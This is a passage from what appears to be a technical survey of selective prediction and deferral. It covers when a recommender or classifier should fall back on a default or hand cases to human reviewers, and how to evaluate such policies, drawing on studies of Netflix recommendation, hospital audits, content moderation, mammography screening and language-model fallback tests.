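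In recommendation, there is a plausible mechanism by which a default could be strongest where the system is most confident. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other received every improvement made during the experiment. The improvements raised total viewing and moved it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure.

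To explain this, Aridor and colleagues use a model in which the recommender either identifies a user's favourite title or falls back on the most popular one. A user whose favourite is the most popular title gets it either way, so she gains nothing from personalisation. The gains come from people who prefer a moderately popular title, because there is enough data for a better algorithm to match it to them. The most obscure titles have too little data, and too few people would put them first.

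If that is right, a gate based on counts would assign the highest confidence to popular titles, which the default already shows. The experiment supports this reading only indirectly, because it compared two versions of a recommender rather than a recommender against a default list.

The average value of a default also varies greatly between groups of users. In the cold-start study of film viewers, the popularity list had a far higher hit rate than the personalised ranking. For Netflix's users, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the current recommender with a popularity list would cut engagement (the chance of watching anything on a given day) by 12%, and that random recommendations would cut it by 16%. A service with both kinds of user needs to compare the default with the personalised ranking separately for each kind.

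### Keeping the baseline until the evidence is good enough

Other methods build the comparison with the default into the selector. The system follows its existing policy, the baseline, except where the data support an improvement with high confidence.

Past records show only what happened under the baseline's choices, and the usual way to correct for this is to reweight them. If the old policy gave a treatment to a quarter of patients of a given kind, each treated patient's outcome counts four times. If users look at the fifth search result one time in five, each click on it counts five times. Reweighting fails for actions the baseline never took. A popularity list that always shows the same hundred films produces no evidence about any other film, so a service has to vary its default a little before it can learn when to depart from it.

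*Robust Generalization and Safe Query-Specialization in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2021) applied the idea to search engines several years before the Confidence Gate Theorem. A search engine can memorise the best order of results for a single query from users' clicks. This can produce a perfect ranking with enough clicks, but the ranking is very poor when there are few, because one stray click can send a page to the top. Most queries are rare, and the paper cites an earlier finding that 97% of queries received fewer than ten clicks in six months.

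Their method, GENSPEC, has three rankings to choose from: the one already in use, a general model trained on all queries, and a memorised ranking for each query. The general model replaces the existing ranking only if

estimated improvement − margin of error > 0,

and a memorised ranking takes over on a query only if it passes the same test for that query. Half of the training clicks go into this comparison, since a memorised ranking will always look perfect on the clicks that produced it.

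An older method put a separate margin of error around each ranking's performance and switched from the default ranking to the new one only if the two ranges didn't overlap. Oosterhuis and de Rijke put a single margin around the difference in performance. Both estimates come from the same clicks, so much of their error is shared and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In one of their tests, this allowed the switch with a tenth of the data the older method needed.

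The experiments used real queries and relevance judgements from three search data sets, with simulated clicks. The point at which memorising became the best choice ranged from about a hundred clicks per query to more than ten thousand, depending on the data set and the noise, so no fixed number of clicks would have worked as a threshold. With its margin of error, GENSPEC never performed worse on average than the existing ranking, though it may have done so on individual queries. The margin also meant that GENSPEC kept using the safer ranking for some time after the memorised one had become better.

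The rule that maximises system value switches as soon as the estimated advantage is positive. Insisting on strong evidence gives up some expected gains, which is reasonable if a visible deterioration harms a service more than an equally large improvement helps it. Later work tries to build protection against deterioration into training instead of testing for it afterwards. One method in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a new ranking policy on an objective that guarantees it will be at least as good as the one in production.

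### Learning when to leave the choice open

Sawarni and colleagues study the same problem for treatments, with an abstention worth a coin toss between treating and not treating plus a small bonus. Their learning algorithm uses no confidence score. It works from disagreement among rules:

1. Split the records in half. On the first half, find the treatment rule with the best estimated result.
2. Collect all the rules whose estimated results are too close to the best for the data to separate them.
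3. Rewrite each of these rules so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one.
4. On the second half, choose the rewritten rule with the best estimated result, counting the bonus for every abstention.

Suppose the best rule is to treat everyone over 60, and treating everyone over 65 looks almost as good. The abstaining rule is then to treat people over 65, not treat people under 60, and abstain in between, where the two rules disagree. El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy for error-free classification also relied on agreement, but only among classifiers that fit the data perfectly.

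The benefit is faster learning. Let regret be the amount by which the learned rule falls short of the best rule in the set that never abstains. With high probability it is at most a constant times

(d · log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p · n · κ²),

where n is the number of records, d measures how flexible the set of rules is, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, p is the bonus, and κ is the smallest probability with which the old policy assigned either option. Apart from the logarithm, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Without abstention, the general rate is 1/√n. A hundred times more data would cut the first to about a hundredth and the second to a tenth.

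This is because a rule that must always choose needs the most data to choose well for patients whose two options are nearly equal. With the bonus, abstaining on those patients is better than choosing either option, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn which option is better.

However, the comparison favors abstention because only the learned rule receives the bonus. If a coin toss replaces each abstention and the bonus disappears, the guarantee goes back to 1/√n. The fast rate is therefore useful only if the fallback is better than a coin toss by about the size of the bonus. The exception is when the treatment makes a difference of at least h for every patient. The algorithm can then run with a bonus of h/2 and use a third portion of the data to decide the cases where it abstained. Under further conditions on the set of rules, the final rule never abstains and still learns at the 1/n rate.

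### Testing the new policy against the baseline

When a baseline policy fills in the abstentions, Sawarni and colleagues adopt the combined policy only if, on fresh data,

estimated gain − z · σ/√n > 0,

where σ is the standard deviation of the gain from case to case, n is now the number of test cases, and z sets the level of confidence. They try several bonuses in turn, from 0 up to 0.20 in their simulations, and adopt the first policy that passes. Five attempts give five chances of a false success, so to keep the overall risk at 5% each test has to meet a 1% standard, for which z is about 2.33.

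Suppose the estimated gain is 0.04 and σ is 0.5. With 1,000 test cases, the left-hand side is 0.04 − 0.037 = 0.003, so the new policy replaces the baseline. With 500 cases and the same estimated gain, it is 0.04 − 0.052 = −0.012, so the baseline stays.

A larger bonus makes the new policy abstain more often, so it departs from the baseline on fewer cases. That can make an improvement easier to prove, because cases on which the two policies agree add no noise. Suppose a new policy gains 0.10 per case on a quarter of cases and loses 0.02 on the rest. Applied everywhere, it gains 0.01 on average. If σ is 1, passing the test with an estimate of that size takes about 54,000 cases. If the policy overrides the baseline only on the good quarter, the average gain rises to 0.025 and σ falls to about 0.5, so about 2,200 cases are enough.

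The bonus can also be interpreted as protection against drift. Suppose outcomes in use may differ from those in the records by a Wasserstein distance of up to α, in whatever way would hurt most. (This distance is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other.) Sawarni and colleagues show that committing to one option then loses α in the worst case, while a coin toss between the options loses α/2. Preparing for the worst case is therefore equivalent to granting a bonus of α/2 for abstaining, and the system should commit only where one option looks better than the other by more than α.

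This gives a designer who expects drift a way to set the margin, which a rating count does not. However, it doesn't identify which cases will drift, and it assumes that the fallback is a coin toss. A baseline can also drift. For example, a popularity list compiled in December is a poor default in July.

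## Escalating cases to a human reviewer

A default list can serve any number of users at once. A human reviewer is slower, costs money and makes mistakes of her own.

In the simplest form of escalation, an agent finishes its task, the selector reads a signal such as the agent's stated confidence, and the system accepts the work or sends it to a reviewer. In the hospital audits that Chatrath and colleagues study, if the agent reports with 85% confidence that a patient had no kidney injury after a CT scan and the threshold is 90%, the report goes to a clinician. The agent runs on every case whatever the threshold, so if all reviews cost the same, the cheapest policy refers the fewest cases.

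### Reliability of agent and reviewer together

READY (short for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is the framework that Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, built for choosing such a policy. Its central formula is

R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h,

where R is the reliability of the agent and its reviewers together, c is coverage, a is the success rate of the work accepted without review, and a_h is the success rate of the work that goes through review. This is the system value with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0, except that the cost of review is kept apart.

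Suppose the system accepts 70% of cases and 85% of those are right. The accepted cases then contribute 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 to overall reliability. If reviewers get 90% of the remaining cases right, reliability is 0.595 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.865. If they get 60% right, it is 0.775, although the agent and the threshold are the same.

Turning the formula round gives the break-even figure, the lowest a_h at which the whole system meets a target Y:

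break-even a_h = (Y − c·a) / (1 − c).

For a target of 0.80, the required reviewer accuracy is (0.80 − 0.595) / 0.3, or about 0.68. An organisation that has never measured its reviewers' accuracy can at least ask whether 68% is realistic for the cases they would receive. For a target of 0.90, the formula gives a figure above 1, so even perfect reviewers couldn't meet the target at this coverage.

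Meeting the target doesn't prove that review helps. Suppose the agent alone would be right on 75% of the referred cases and the reviewers are right on 70%. The system's reliability is then 0.805, which meets the 0.80 target, but it would be 0.82 without reviewers. Review can also help when the system misses the target. If the agent would be right on only half of the referred cases and the reviewers are right on 60%, review raises reliability from 0.745 to 0.775. Whether to refer a case therefore depends on the advantage of acting rather than on the break-even figure.

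The value of a_h also depends on which cases the system sends. A reviewer might be right on 60% of the hardest tenth of cases, 80% of the next fifth and 95% of the rest. She would then be right on 88.5% of all cases, but on only about 73% of the hardest 30%, which are the cases she receives at a coverage of 0.7. Using her overall accuracy in the formula would give a reliability of 0.86 at that coverage, when the true figure is 0.815. Moving the threshold therefore changes all three quantities on the right-hand side of the formula, and a measurement of a_h at one threshold may not hold at another.

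### Sixteen systems on 750 audits

Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 agent systems on the same 750 audits, using half of the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. For a reliability target of 76%, they chose the threshold that required the least review while keeping estimated reliability on the first half at 81% or higher, a safety margin of five points. The resulting policy qualified if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability in the second half was at least 76%. Across all targets, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with the margin and 46% without it.

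Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. The difference comes from how well their stated confidence separated correct audits from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct audit had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). On the second half of the cases, about 84% of the work accepted from Sonnet 5 was right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4, even though the policy accepted more from Sonnet 5. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost uncorrelated with this ranking ability, so comparing accuracies would not have revealed the difference.

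However, no clinician reviewed any of these audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review gets 90% of referred cases right, for every system and at every threshold. They say so plainly, and they report break-even figures of 0.805 for GPT-5.4 and 0.677 for Sonnet 5. (These are stricter than the plain formula would give, because they use the lower confidence bound for the accepted work.) They also repeated the whole procedure with other assumptions:

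| Assumed success rate of reviewed work | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 0.85 | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 0.90 | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 0.95 | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 1.00 | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two systems are 27 points apart with weak reviewers and less than two points apart with perfect ones. Sonnet 5 needs less review in every row, but the value of its better confidence signal depends on how good the reviewers are, and no reviewers were observed. Assuming a single rate also treats the two systems' referrals as equally easy to review, but the cases and the attached reports differ, so the true rates could differ too.

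The assumption also limits the combined reliability of accepted and reviewed work to 90%, because the accepted work was less than 90% reliable at every threshold.

GLM-5.2 referred only 10.9% of cases to review. Its estimated reliability was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. Better reviewers wouldn't have changed that, because raising a_h from 0.9 to 1 on so few cases adds only about one point. Gemini-3.1-Pro stated just five different confidence values in all 750 audits, which left few thresholds to choose from. The only one that met the requirement on the first half sent every case to review. Gemini-3.1-Pro therefore qualified only nominally, with a reliability of exactly 0.90, the figure assumed for the reviewers.

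The amount of review needed also depends on how success is defined. In 21.9% of the 12,000 runs, the agent's investigation had a disqualifying defect, sometimes even when the verdict was correct. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average review rate across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 then needed 46.9% review and Sonnet 5 needed 41.6%, about half the previous gap.

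### Escalating before the work is finished

All of these results come from replaying saved runs. The agent has already finished when the selector reads its confidence, so the threshold can't affect the run. One run per case is therefore enough to evaluate every threshold.

That no longer works if a reviewer can step in during the task. Suppose an agent reads the wrong time for the CT scan early in an audit, and a clinician notices and corrects it. The agent will then look up different blood values and may reach a different verdict, with a different level of confidence. The saved run shows only what happened without the correction. To find out what the policy does, someone has to run the agent with the policy in place, with real or simulated reviewers.

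Comparing 20 thresholds for finished work on 375 cases takes 375 runs, while comparing 20 policies for stepping in during a task takes 7,500, and any change to the policy means starting again. Simulated reviewers make these runs easier but require assumptions about when people step in and how good their corrections are. Chatrath and colleagues define the problem for this setting and leave the experiments to future work. Shaikh's rule for when to escalate partway through a task is therefore harder to check than a threshold on finished work.

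Even for finished work, replay shows what the agent did on each case but not what a reviewer would have done with that case.

### From a reviewer budget to a price

The general rule is to refer a case whenever the benefits of review outweigh its drawbacks. In a hospital, 60 of every 100 audits might meet this rule when clinicians have time to review only 30, so the hospital has to choose the 30 that would benefit most from review.

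The gain from review is q(x) − p(x), the chance that the work is right after review minus the chance that it is right without review. The best policy refers the cases whose gain is above a threshold k, set just high enough to keep referrals within the budget. This threshold replaces the fee per referral in the earlier formulas. It rises as reviewers become scarcer, and it is zero if they have time for every case that would benefit.

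Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, prove a general version of this result, in which a budget is one of several possible constraints. Their best rule sometimes has to decide at random. Three invented types of audit illustrate why, assuming the hospital's other audits gain nothing from review.

| Type of audit | Share of all cases | Gain per review | Total gain if all are reviewed |
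|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.30 | 0.0600 |
| B | 15% | 0.28 | 0.0420 |
| C | 15% | 0.27 | 0.0405 |

The clinicians can review 30% of all cases. If the rule must treat all audits of one type alike, the hospital cannot refer both A and B, because together they exceed this limit. It can refer A alone, for a total gain of 0.060, or B and C, for 0.0825. Referring B and C is better, although it leaves out the audits that benefit most from review. If the rule may randomise, it can refer all of A and a random two-thirds of B, for a total gain of 0.088. The marginal value of review capacity is then 0.28 per case, the gain on type B.

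With three types of case, it is possible to check every combination. With hundreds, choosing which types to refer becomes the knapsack problem, which asks which items of different sizes and values to pack into a bag of limited capacity. Charusaie and Samadi prove that finding the best rule without randomisation under a referral budget is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. Randomising removes this difficulty, because the best rule then refers every case whose expected benefit from review is above a threshold, refers none below it, and uses chance only for cases exactly at the threshold. The threshold is easy to find because the share of referred cases never rises as it goes up.

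If the selector's scores are finely graded, hardly any cases tie and the random part is negligible. It would have mattered with Gemini-3.1-Pro, because about two-thirds of its audits had the same top confidence. A threshold had to accept all of them or none, so the required review jumped from about a third of the cases to all of them. Reviewing a random share of that top group would have met the requirement on the first half with a review rate between those two. A hospital that dislikes choosing at random which patients' records get a second look could ask for a better signal to separate the tied cases.

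The same method can handle fairness between groups, which doesn't fit the case-by-case formula. Once the penalty for unfairness is known, each case again has a value, adjusted for its group and the reviewer's probable decision. Charusaie and Samadi also warn that a fair model and a fair reviewer can be unfair in combination, so checking each separately isn't enough. Their experiments tested fairness constraints but not reviewer budgets, and in the larger of the two they simulated the human.

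### Review queues

A budget of 30 reviews per 100 cases is an average. It doesn't prevent 40 difficult cases from arriving in the same hour.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media platforms. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In the paper's model, the AI immediately decides whether to keep or remove a new post, and separately decides whether to add it to a review queue. The first decision stands until a reviewer reaches the post, so a harmful post that the AI kept has done most of its damage if it waits in the queue for a week.

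Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. They remove posts above the upper one, keep posts below the lower one and review those in between. Lykouris and Weng have two objections. The first is that review isn't always useful when the average harm is close to the borderline. Suppose every post of one type does slight harm, 0.1 per day. The AI should remove such posts, and a reviewer would never disagree. Posts of another type are harmless 80% of the time, with a benefit of 2 per day, and harmful 20% of the time, with a harm of 3 per day. Their average benefit is 1 per day, so the AI keeps them all, at an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 per day from the harmful ones. Fixed thresholds around zero would send only the first type to review, although only the second would benefit from it.

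Their other objection is that fixed thresholds ignore the queue. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to review when

weight × (expected daily loss without review) × (days the post will attract views) > number of posts of the same type already waiting.

If posts of the second type attract views for ten days, the expected loss is 6. With a weight of 2, the platform sends such a post to review as long as fewer than 12 posts of that type are waiting. A post that would be reviewed in a quiet hour may therefore not be reviewed in a busy one. The queue length has the same function as k, but it adjusts automatically as posts and reviewers come and go. It also accounts for the delay each post causes the others, which the general formula leaves out.

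The paper measures a rule by how far its average loss exceeds that of an idealised benchmark with the same reviewers. For the paper's rule, the excess grows at most with the square root of the longest time that posts attract views. If the platform relies on the AI alone or on reviewers alone, the excess can grow in direct proportion to that time. In simulations, the paper's rule also did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

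When the platform doesn't yet know how harmful each type of post is, reviews also provide the labels from which the AI learns. If the AI confidently misjudges a type, posts of that type may never reach a reviewer, so nobody discovers the mistake. A second version of the rule therefore reserves a place at the front of the queue for one post at a time, chosen because its label would help the AI most.

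In the model, reviewers are always right, so a_h is 1 for any post they reach in time. The model includes the loss from waiting but not the possibility that reviewers become careless when the queue is long. If they do, a referral made in a busy hour leads to more loss from waiting and is less likely to get a correct decision.

### How people handle referred cases

Tests of how well people do on the cases a machine passes to them suggest caution about assuming a_h = 0.9.

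*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* reports an experiment in which people looked for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. In past records, individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the images and the model on 97.2%. Those records suggested that deferring just 1% of images to a human would be more accurate than using either alone, and the researchers estimated that it would cut a month's human work from 302 hours to about three. But when 198 newly recruited participants judged 80 of the deferred images, they were right only 58.4% of the time without any message from the AI. The two human figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different people and the researchers chose the 80 images so that the model was right on exactly half. However, the deferred images were clearly much harder, since the model was right on 97.8%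 of the images it kept and 57.7% of all those it deferred.

Telling participants about the deferral raised their accuracy to 61.9%, but adding the AI's prediction to that message brought it back to about 59%. Showing the prediction without mentioning the deferral lowered it to about 56%. Most of the harm came from images the model got wrong. On those, people who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions, and so did worse than guessing.

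This is a bigger problem for escalation than for deferral, since a reviewer normally starts with the agent's answer in front of her. It might help to have her reach her own verdict before she opens the agent's report, though the review would take longer. The researchers don't expect their exact pattern to carry over to other tasks, and two experts who took the same test responded somewhat differently from the other participants.

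The kind of mistake people make can change without a significant change in a_h. When the AI deferred in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians' treatment accuracy was 55%, not significantly below the 62% without AI. But they failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, up from 31%, while the rate of unnecessary treatments hardly changed (41% against 40%). The formula for R counts both errors alike, although undertreatment may be more harmful for these patients. A hospital in this position would need READY's optional second requirement, which limits a loss that gives severe failures more weight.

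The AI in this study deferred on only some of a patient's possible conditions and showed its predictions for the others. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the visible predictions may have drawn attention away from the conditions on which it deferred. The effect was concentrated among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, whose rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher than without AI, compared with 2 points for those with experience. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

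The study isolates the human response and doesn't test a working referral rule. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and some correct ones, so that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real selector would show clinicians some wrong predictions.

### A trial of a whole workflow

The largest test of escalation in practice comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening ...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read the scans without AI. In the other, an AI risk score helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and the radiologists also had AI support while reading. The fallback was a second reader. Unlike in the Spanish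 trial, the AI did not clear any scans on its own.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading workload (ecancer, 2026).

Because the trial assigned women to groups at random, it is strong evidence about the workflow as a whole. It also avoids the main weakness of the simulations, because it measured results with real radiologists who knew what the AI had done and could respond to it. A screening programme with similar patients and staff that adopted the entire workflow could reasonably expect similar results.

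There is much less evidence about the referral rule. The rule probably explains the reduced workload, because it removed most of the second readings. It is less clear that the rule explains the extra cancers detected. The AI support may have helped radiologists see tumours they would have missed, and that gain could have hidden a small loss from giving most scans a single reader. The trial also doesn't show whether the cut-off was in the right place, or whether second readers were most useful on the scans with the highest scores. To isolate the rule's effect, a trial would have to give radiologists the same AI support in both groups and use the risk score to set the number of readers in only one of them.

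## How to test a selective policy

A randomised trial like the Swedish one measures the results of a whole workflow, but few teams can run a new trial every time they change a threshold. Most have to judge a selective policy from records, usually with measures developed for abstention. Those measures describe only the system's own output, so a policy can score well on them while handing over the wrong cases.

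### What the usual measures leave out

Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. To estimate it, a tester sorts cases into confidence bands, compares the average confidence in each band with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps. Chow's rule depends on this error being small, because it compares a probability with a fixed number. But if a system gives every case the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, it has no calibration error, yet its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to act on.

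The AUROC of the confidence score is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the hospital audits, Sonnet 5 had a higher AUROC than GPT-5.4. The AUROC doesn't measure how often the system is right, so a poor classifier can have the same AUROC as an excellent one.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) combines accuracy and ranking by averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose a classifier answers ten cases and gets two wrong. With the cases ordered from most to least confident, the table shows how the measures change with the positions of the two errors. Lower is better in the last two columns.

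| Positions of the two errors | AUROC | AURC | Corrected area (AUGRC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 10th | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5th and 6th | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4th and 6th | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The first two rows have the same accuracy and AUROC, but their AURCs differ by a factor of two. The third row has a worse ranking than the first but a much better AURC. When the top-ranked case is an error, the selective risk is 100% if the system answers one case and 50% if it answers two, and these high values dominate the average.

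Traub and colleagues' correction divides the errors by the number of all cases instead of the number answered. The area under the new curve, the AUGRC, is

(1 − AUROC) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy) + ½ · (1 − accuracy)².

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, averaged over every level of coverage. For the original ten-case example, with an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.81, it is 0.05. The AUGRC improves whenever accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, which is not true of the AURC.

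The correction changed the three best scores on five of the six image datasets on which Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores. On one dataset, a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking got a better AURC, because the better method had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Still, confident errors should matter a great deal to a team that plans to answer only its most confident tenth of cases, and for that team the selective risk at 10% coverage is more useful than either area.

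Some researchers instead use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. It measures calibration and ranking together, so a confidence score that ranks cases perfectly can still get a poor Brier score because its probabilities are too high.

These formulas don't account for what happens to a case after the system hands it over. In the melanoma example, where the doctor is weakest on the rare type, the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.59 and an AUGRC of 0.104. Reversing the order sends the common type to the doctor first and worsens the AUROC to 0.41 and the AUGRC to 0.136, but only the reversed order includes the best policy.

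### A curve that includes the fallback

Plotting system value against the share of cases handed over gives a better picture. The curve runs from the value of always acting, on the left, to the value of never acting, on the right. A straight line between these ends shows what handing over cases at random would achieve, so a selector whose curve falls below the line does worse than choosing cases at random.

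In the melanoma example, the curve for the confidence threshold stays below the random line and is highest at its right end, where the doctor sees every patient. With the order reversed, the curve stays above the line and peaks once the doctor sees all the patients of the common type.

The slope at any point on the curve is the advantage of acting on the next case to be handed over, with the sign changed. Over the first fifth of the threshold's curve, for example, the value falls by 0.15 per patient referred, because acting on the rare type has an advantage of 0.15. A team should therefore look for the highest point on the curve, or the highest point within its budget if reviewers are limited. The same plot would have shown that users of the ranking gate did worse while its selective accuracy rose.

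Chatrath and colleagues follow this approach in part. They use AURC and AUROC only to diagnose the confidence signal, and base the decision to deploy on the combined reliability of the agent and reviewers. But they assumed that reviewers succeed on 90% of cases at every threshold, so their results can't show the effect of reviewers doing better on some cases than others.

### Outcomes missing from the records

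Drawing the whole curve requires the results of both acting and the fallback on the same cases. A research dataset may contain both, but a working system usually doesn't. A clinic that sends 40% of its scans to a radiologist doesn't have her decisions on the other 60%. Her average accuracy on the scans she read is a poor guide to how she would have done on the rest, because the selector chose which ones she read.

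*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) analyses handing a case to a human the way a medical researcher analyses giving a drug. The effect on one case is the result when the human decides minus the result when the model decides. What a tester can estimate depends on which of the two results is missing.

The easier situation is that of an online platform whose model screens posts for hate speech and passes some to moderators. The platform can run its model on every post, including those that moderators decided. It can then work out the effect for each deferred post and take the average, which has a simple relation to the figure that most studies report:

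gain in overall accuracy over the model alone = share deferred × average effect on the deferred cases.

If deferring 10% of posts to moderators raises overall accuracy by two points, the moderators are 20 points more accurate than the model on those posts. An outside auditor can work this out from the share of posts deferred and the overall accuracy with and without deferral, without seeing the model's prediction on any post.

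The platform can also use these records to estimate what would happen if it deferred fewer posts, because it has both the model's and a moderator's decision on every post it would no longer defer. This assumes that moderators' accuracy doesn't change with their workload. The platform can't use the records to estimate what would happen if it deferred more posts, because no moderator has judged the posts that the model decided itself.

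Testing is harder for a hospital that adds a model to an existing clinic. The hospital wants to know whether the model does better than its doctors on the cases the model now decides, but it has no doctors' decisions for those cases. An auditor has a similar problem if a company won't release its model's predictions for deferred cases.

A regression discontinuity estimates the effect of deferring by comparing cases just above and just below the referral threshold. Suppose cases with a referral score of 0.70 or more go to a doctor, and the model decides the rest. A case at 0.699 and a case at 0.701 should be almost equally hard, but the model decides the first and a doctor decides the second. If the model is right on 78% of the cases just below the threshold and doctors are right on 84% of those just above, deferring at the threshold raises accuracy by an estimated six percentage points. To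 calculate this, the tester fits a line to the results on each side and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold.

Subtracting the burden of the fallback from this gap gives the slope of the system value curve at the current threshold. If the burden of a referral is equivalent to two points, the six-point gap means the hospital should refer slightly more cases. At the best threshold, the gap equals the burden. But the method doesn't measure cases far from the threshold, so it can't show how far to move it.

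It also assumes that the expected accuracy of the model and of the doctor would each change smoothly with the score around the threshold. People who know the scoring rule could break this assumption by pushing their own cases across the threshold. Palomba and colleagues warn that doctors could also break it by trying harder on deferred cases. That is a problem only if the aim is to compare the model with an unaided doctor, since extra effort on deferred cases is part of the fallback's value.

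No test can prove the assumption, but three checks can cast doubt on it:

- The number of cases should not jump at the threshold.
- Characteristics fixed before the decision, such as a patient's age, should not jump there either.
- The same calculation at a false threshold, where nothing changes hands, should find no effect.

Palomba and colleagues tried both methods with seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets. For the real datasets, they used an annotator's past label as the human decision. The table gives the average effects in percentage points for the most accurate system on three of the datasets. The last column shows the effect multiplied by the share of cases deferred.

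| Data | Effect when humans decide every case | Effect per deferred case when humans decide 10% | Gain in overall accuracy when humans decide 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 9.5 | 41.7 | about 4.2 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 1.9 | 26.5 | about 2.7 |
| Hate speech | 1.9 | 29.5 | about 3.0 |

On the photograph and hate speech data, deferring the right tenth of cases to humans gained more than deferring all of them. On the synthetic data, the effect per deferred case was largest when humans decided a tenth of cases, but the overall gain was more than twice as large when they decided every case. The largest effect per deferred case may apply to very few cases, so choosing the coverage that produces it, as Palomba and colleagues suggest a tester might, would be a mistake for anyone who cares about system value.

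On galaxy images, where the model was better than the human, deferring did harm when humans decided more than about 30% of cases and had no clear benefit when they decided fewer. On chest X-rays, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images of male patients by up to 26 points, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that the system benefited men but not women. The evidence is thin, since the test set had about 900 images and only a fifth were deferred when the effect for men was largest. A hospital should still run the same comparison on its own patients.

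The regression discontinuity worked well on the synthetic data. The estimated gap was −36 points when the model decided 20% of cases, not significant at 40% or 50%, and +49 points at 60%. Consistent with these estimates, overall accuracy peaked between 40% and 50%. On the real data, most of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The synthetic test set had 10,000 cases and the real ones had between about 900 and 5,000, so a single clinic may need to collect cases for a long time before this method helps.

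A more direct solution is to have a reviewer judge a small random sample of the cases the system keeps. Palomba and colleagues dismiss an earlier method that relied on random abstention, because deferring patients by chance would be impractical or unethical. A second opinion on a random sample mostly avoids that objection, as long as nobody loses a decision they would otherwise have had. It takes reviewers' time, and they may behave differently if they know a case is only a check.

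### Models that have to apply the rule themselves

Some systems leave the selection to a language model, which receives a list of options and an instruction about when to choose the fallback. The model may not follow the instruction, even if the policy it describes is good.

Xie and colleagues designed the Paired Fallback Robustness Test to detect this. The model sorts each input into one of 15 named categories or a fallback called "Other". In one version of the request, the input's true category is on the list. In the other, a different category replaces it, so the right choice is "Other". Each version comes in two wordings with the same meaning, one listing the categories that "Other" covers and one defining it as everything not on the list. A model passes the test for an input only if it answers all four requests correctly.

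One input asked how far it is from Denver to Aspen. When "distance" was on the list, the model Intern chose it under both wordings. When "distance" moved to the fallback, Intern chose "Other" under the first wording and the category for mountains under the second.

Xie and colleagues first had Intern classify 500 questions with no fallback option, and it classified 329 correctly. On those 329, with the second wording, it was right 97.9% of the time when the correct category was on the list and 23.1% of the time when the right choice was "Other". Intern therefore missed most of the "Other" cases for some reason besides failing to recognise the category. Another model, JevK5, was given the correct category with each question. Under the same wording, it made no mistakes when that category was on the list, but chose "Other" in only 14.8% of the cases that required it.

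Across four models and three datasets, the share of inputs passing all four requests ranged from 18.2% to 81.0%. Average accuracy can hide many changes in individual choices. On one dataset, JevK5's success rate on fallback cases differed by less than two points between the wordings, yet a third of its choices changed. Renaming the fallback from "Other" to "None" cut one model's success on pairs of requests from 43.8% to 22.7%.

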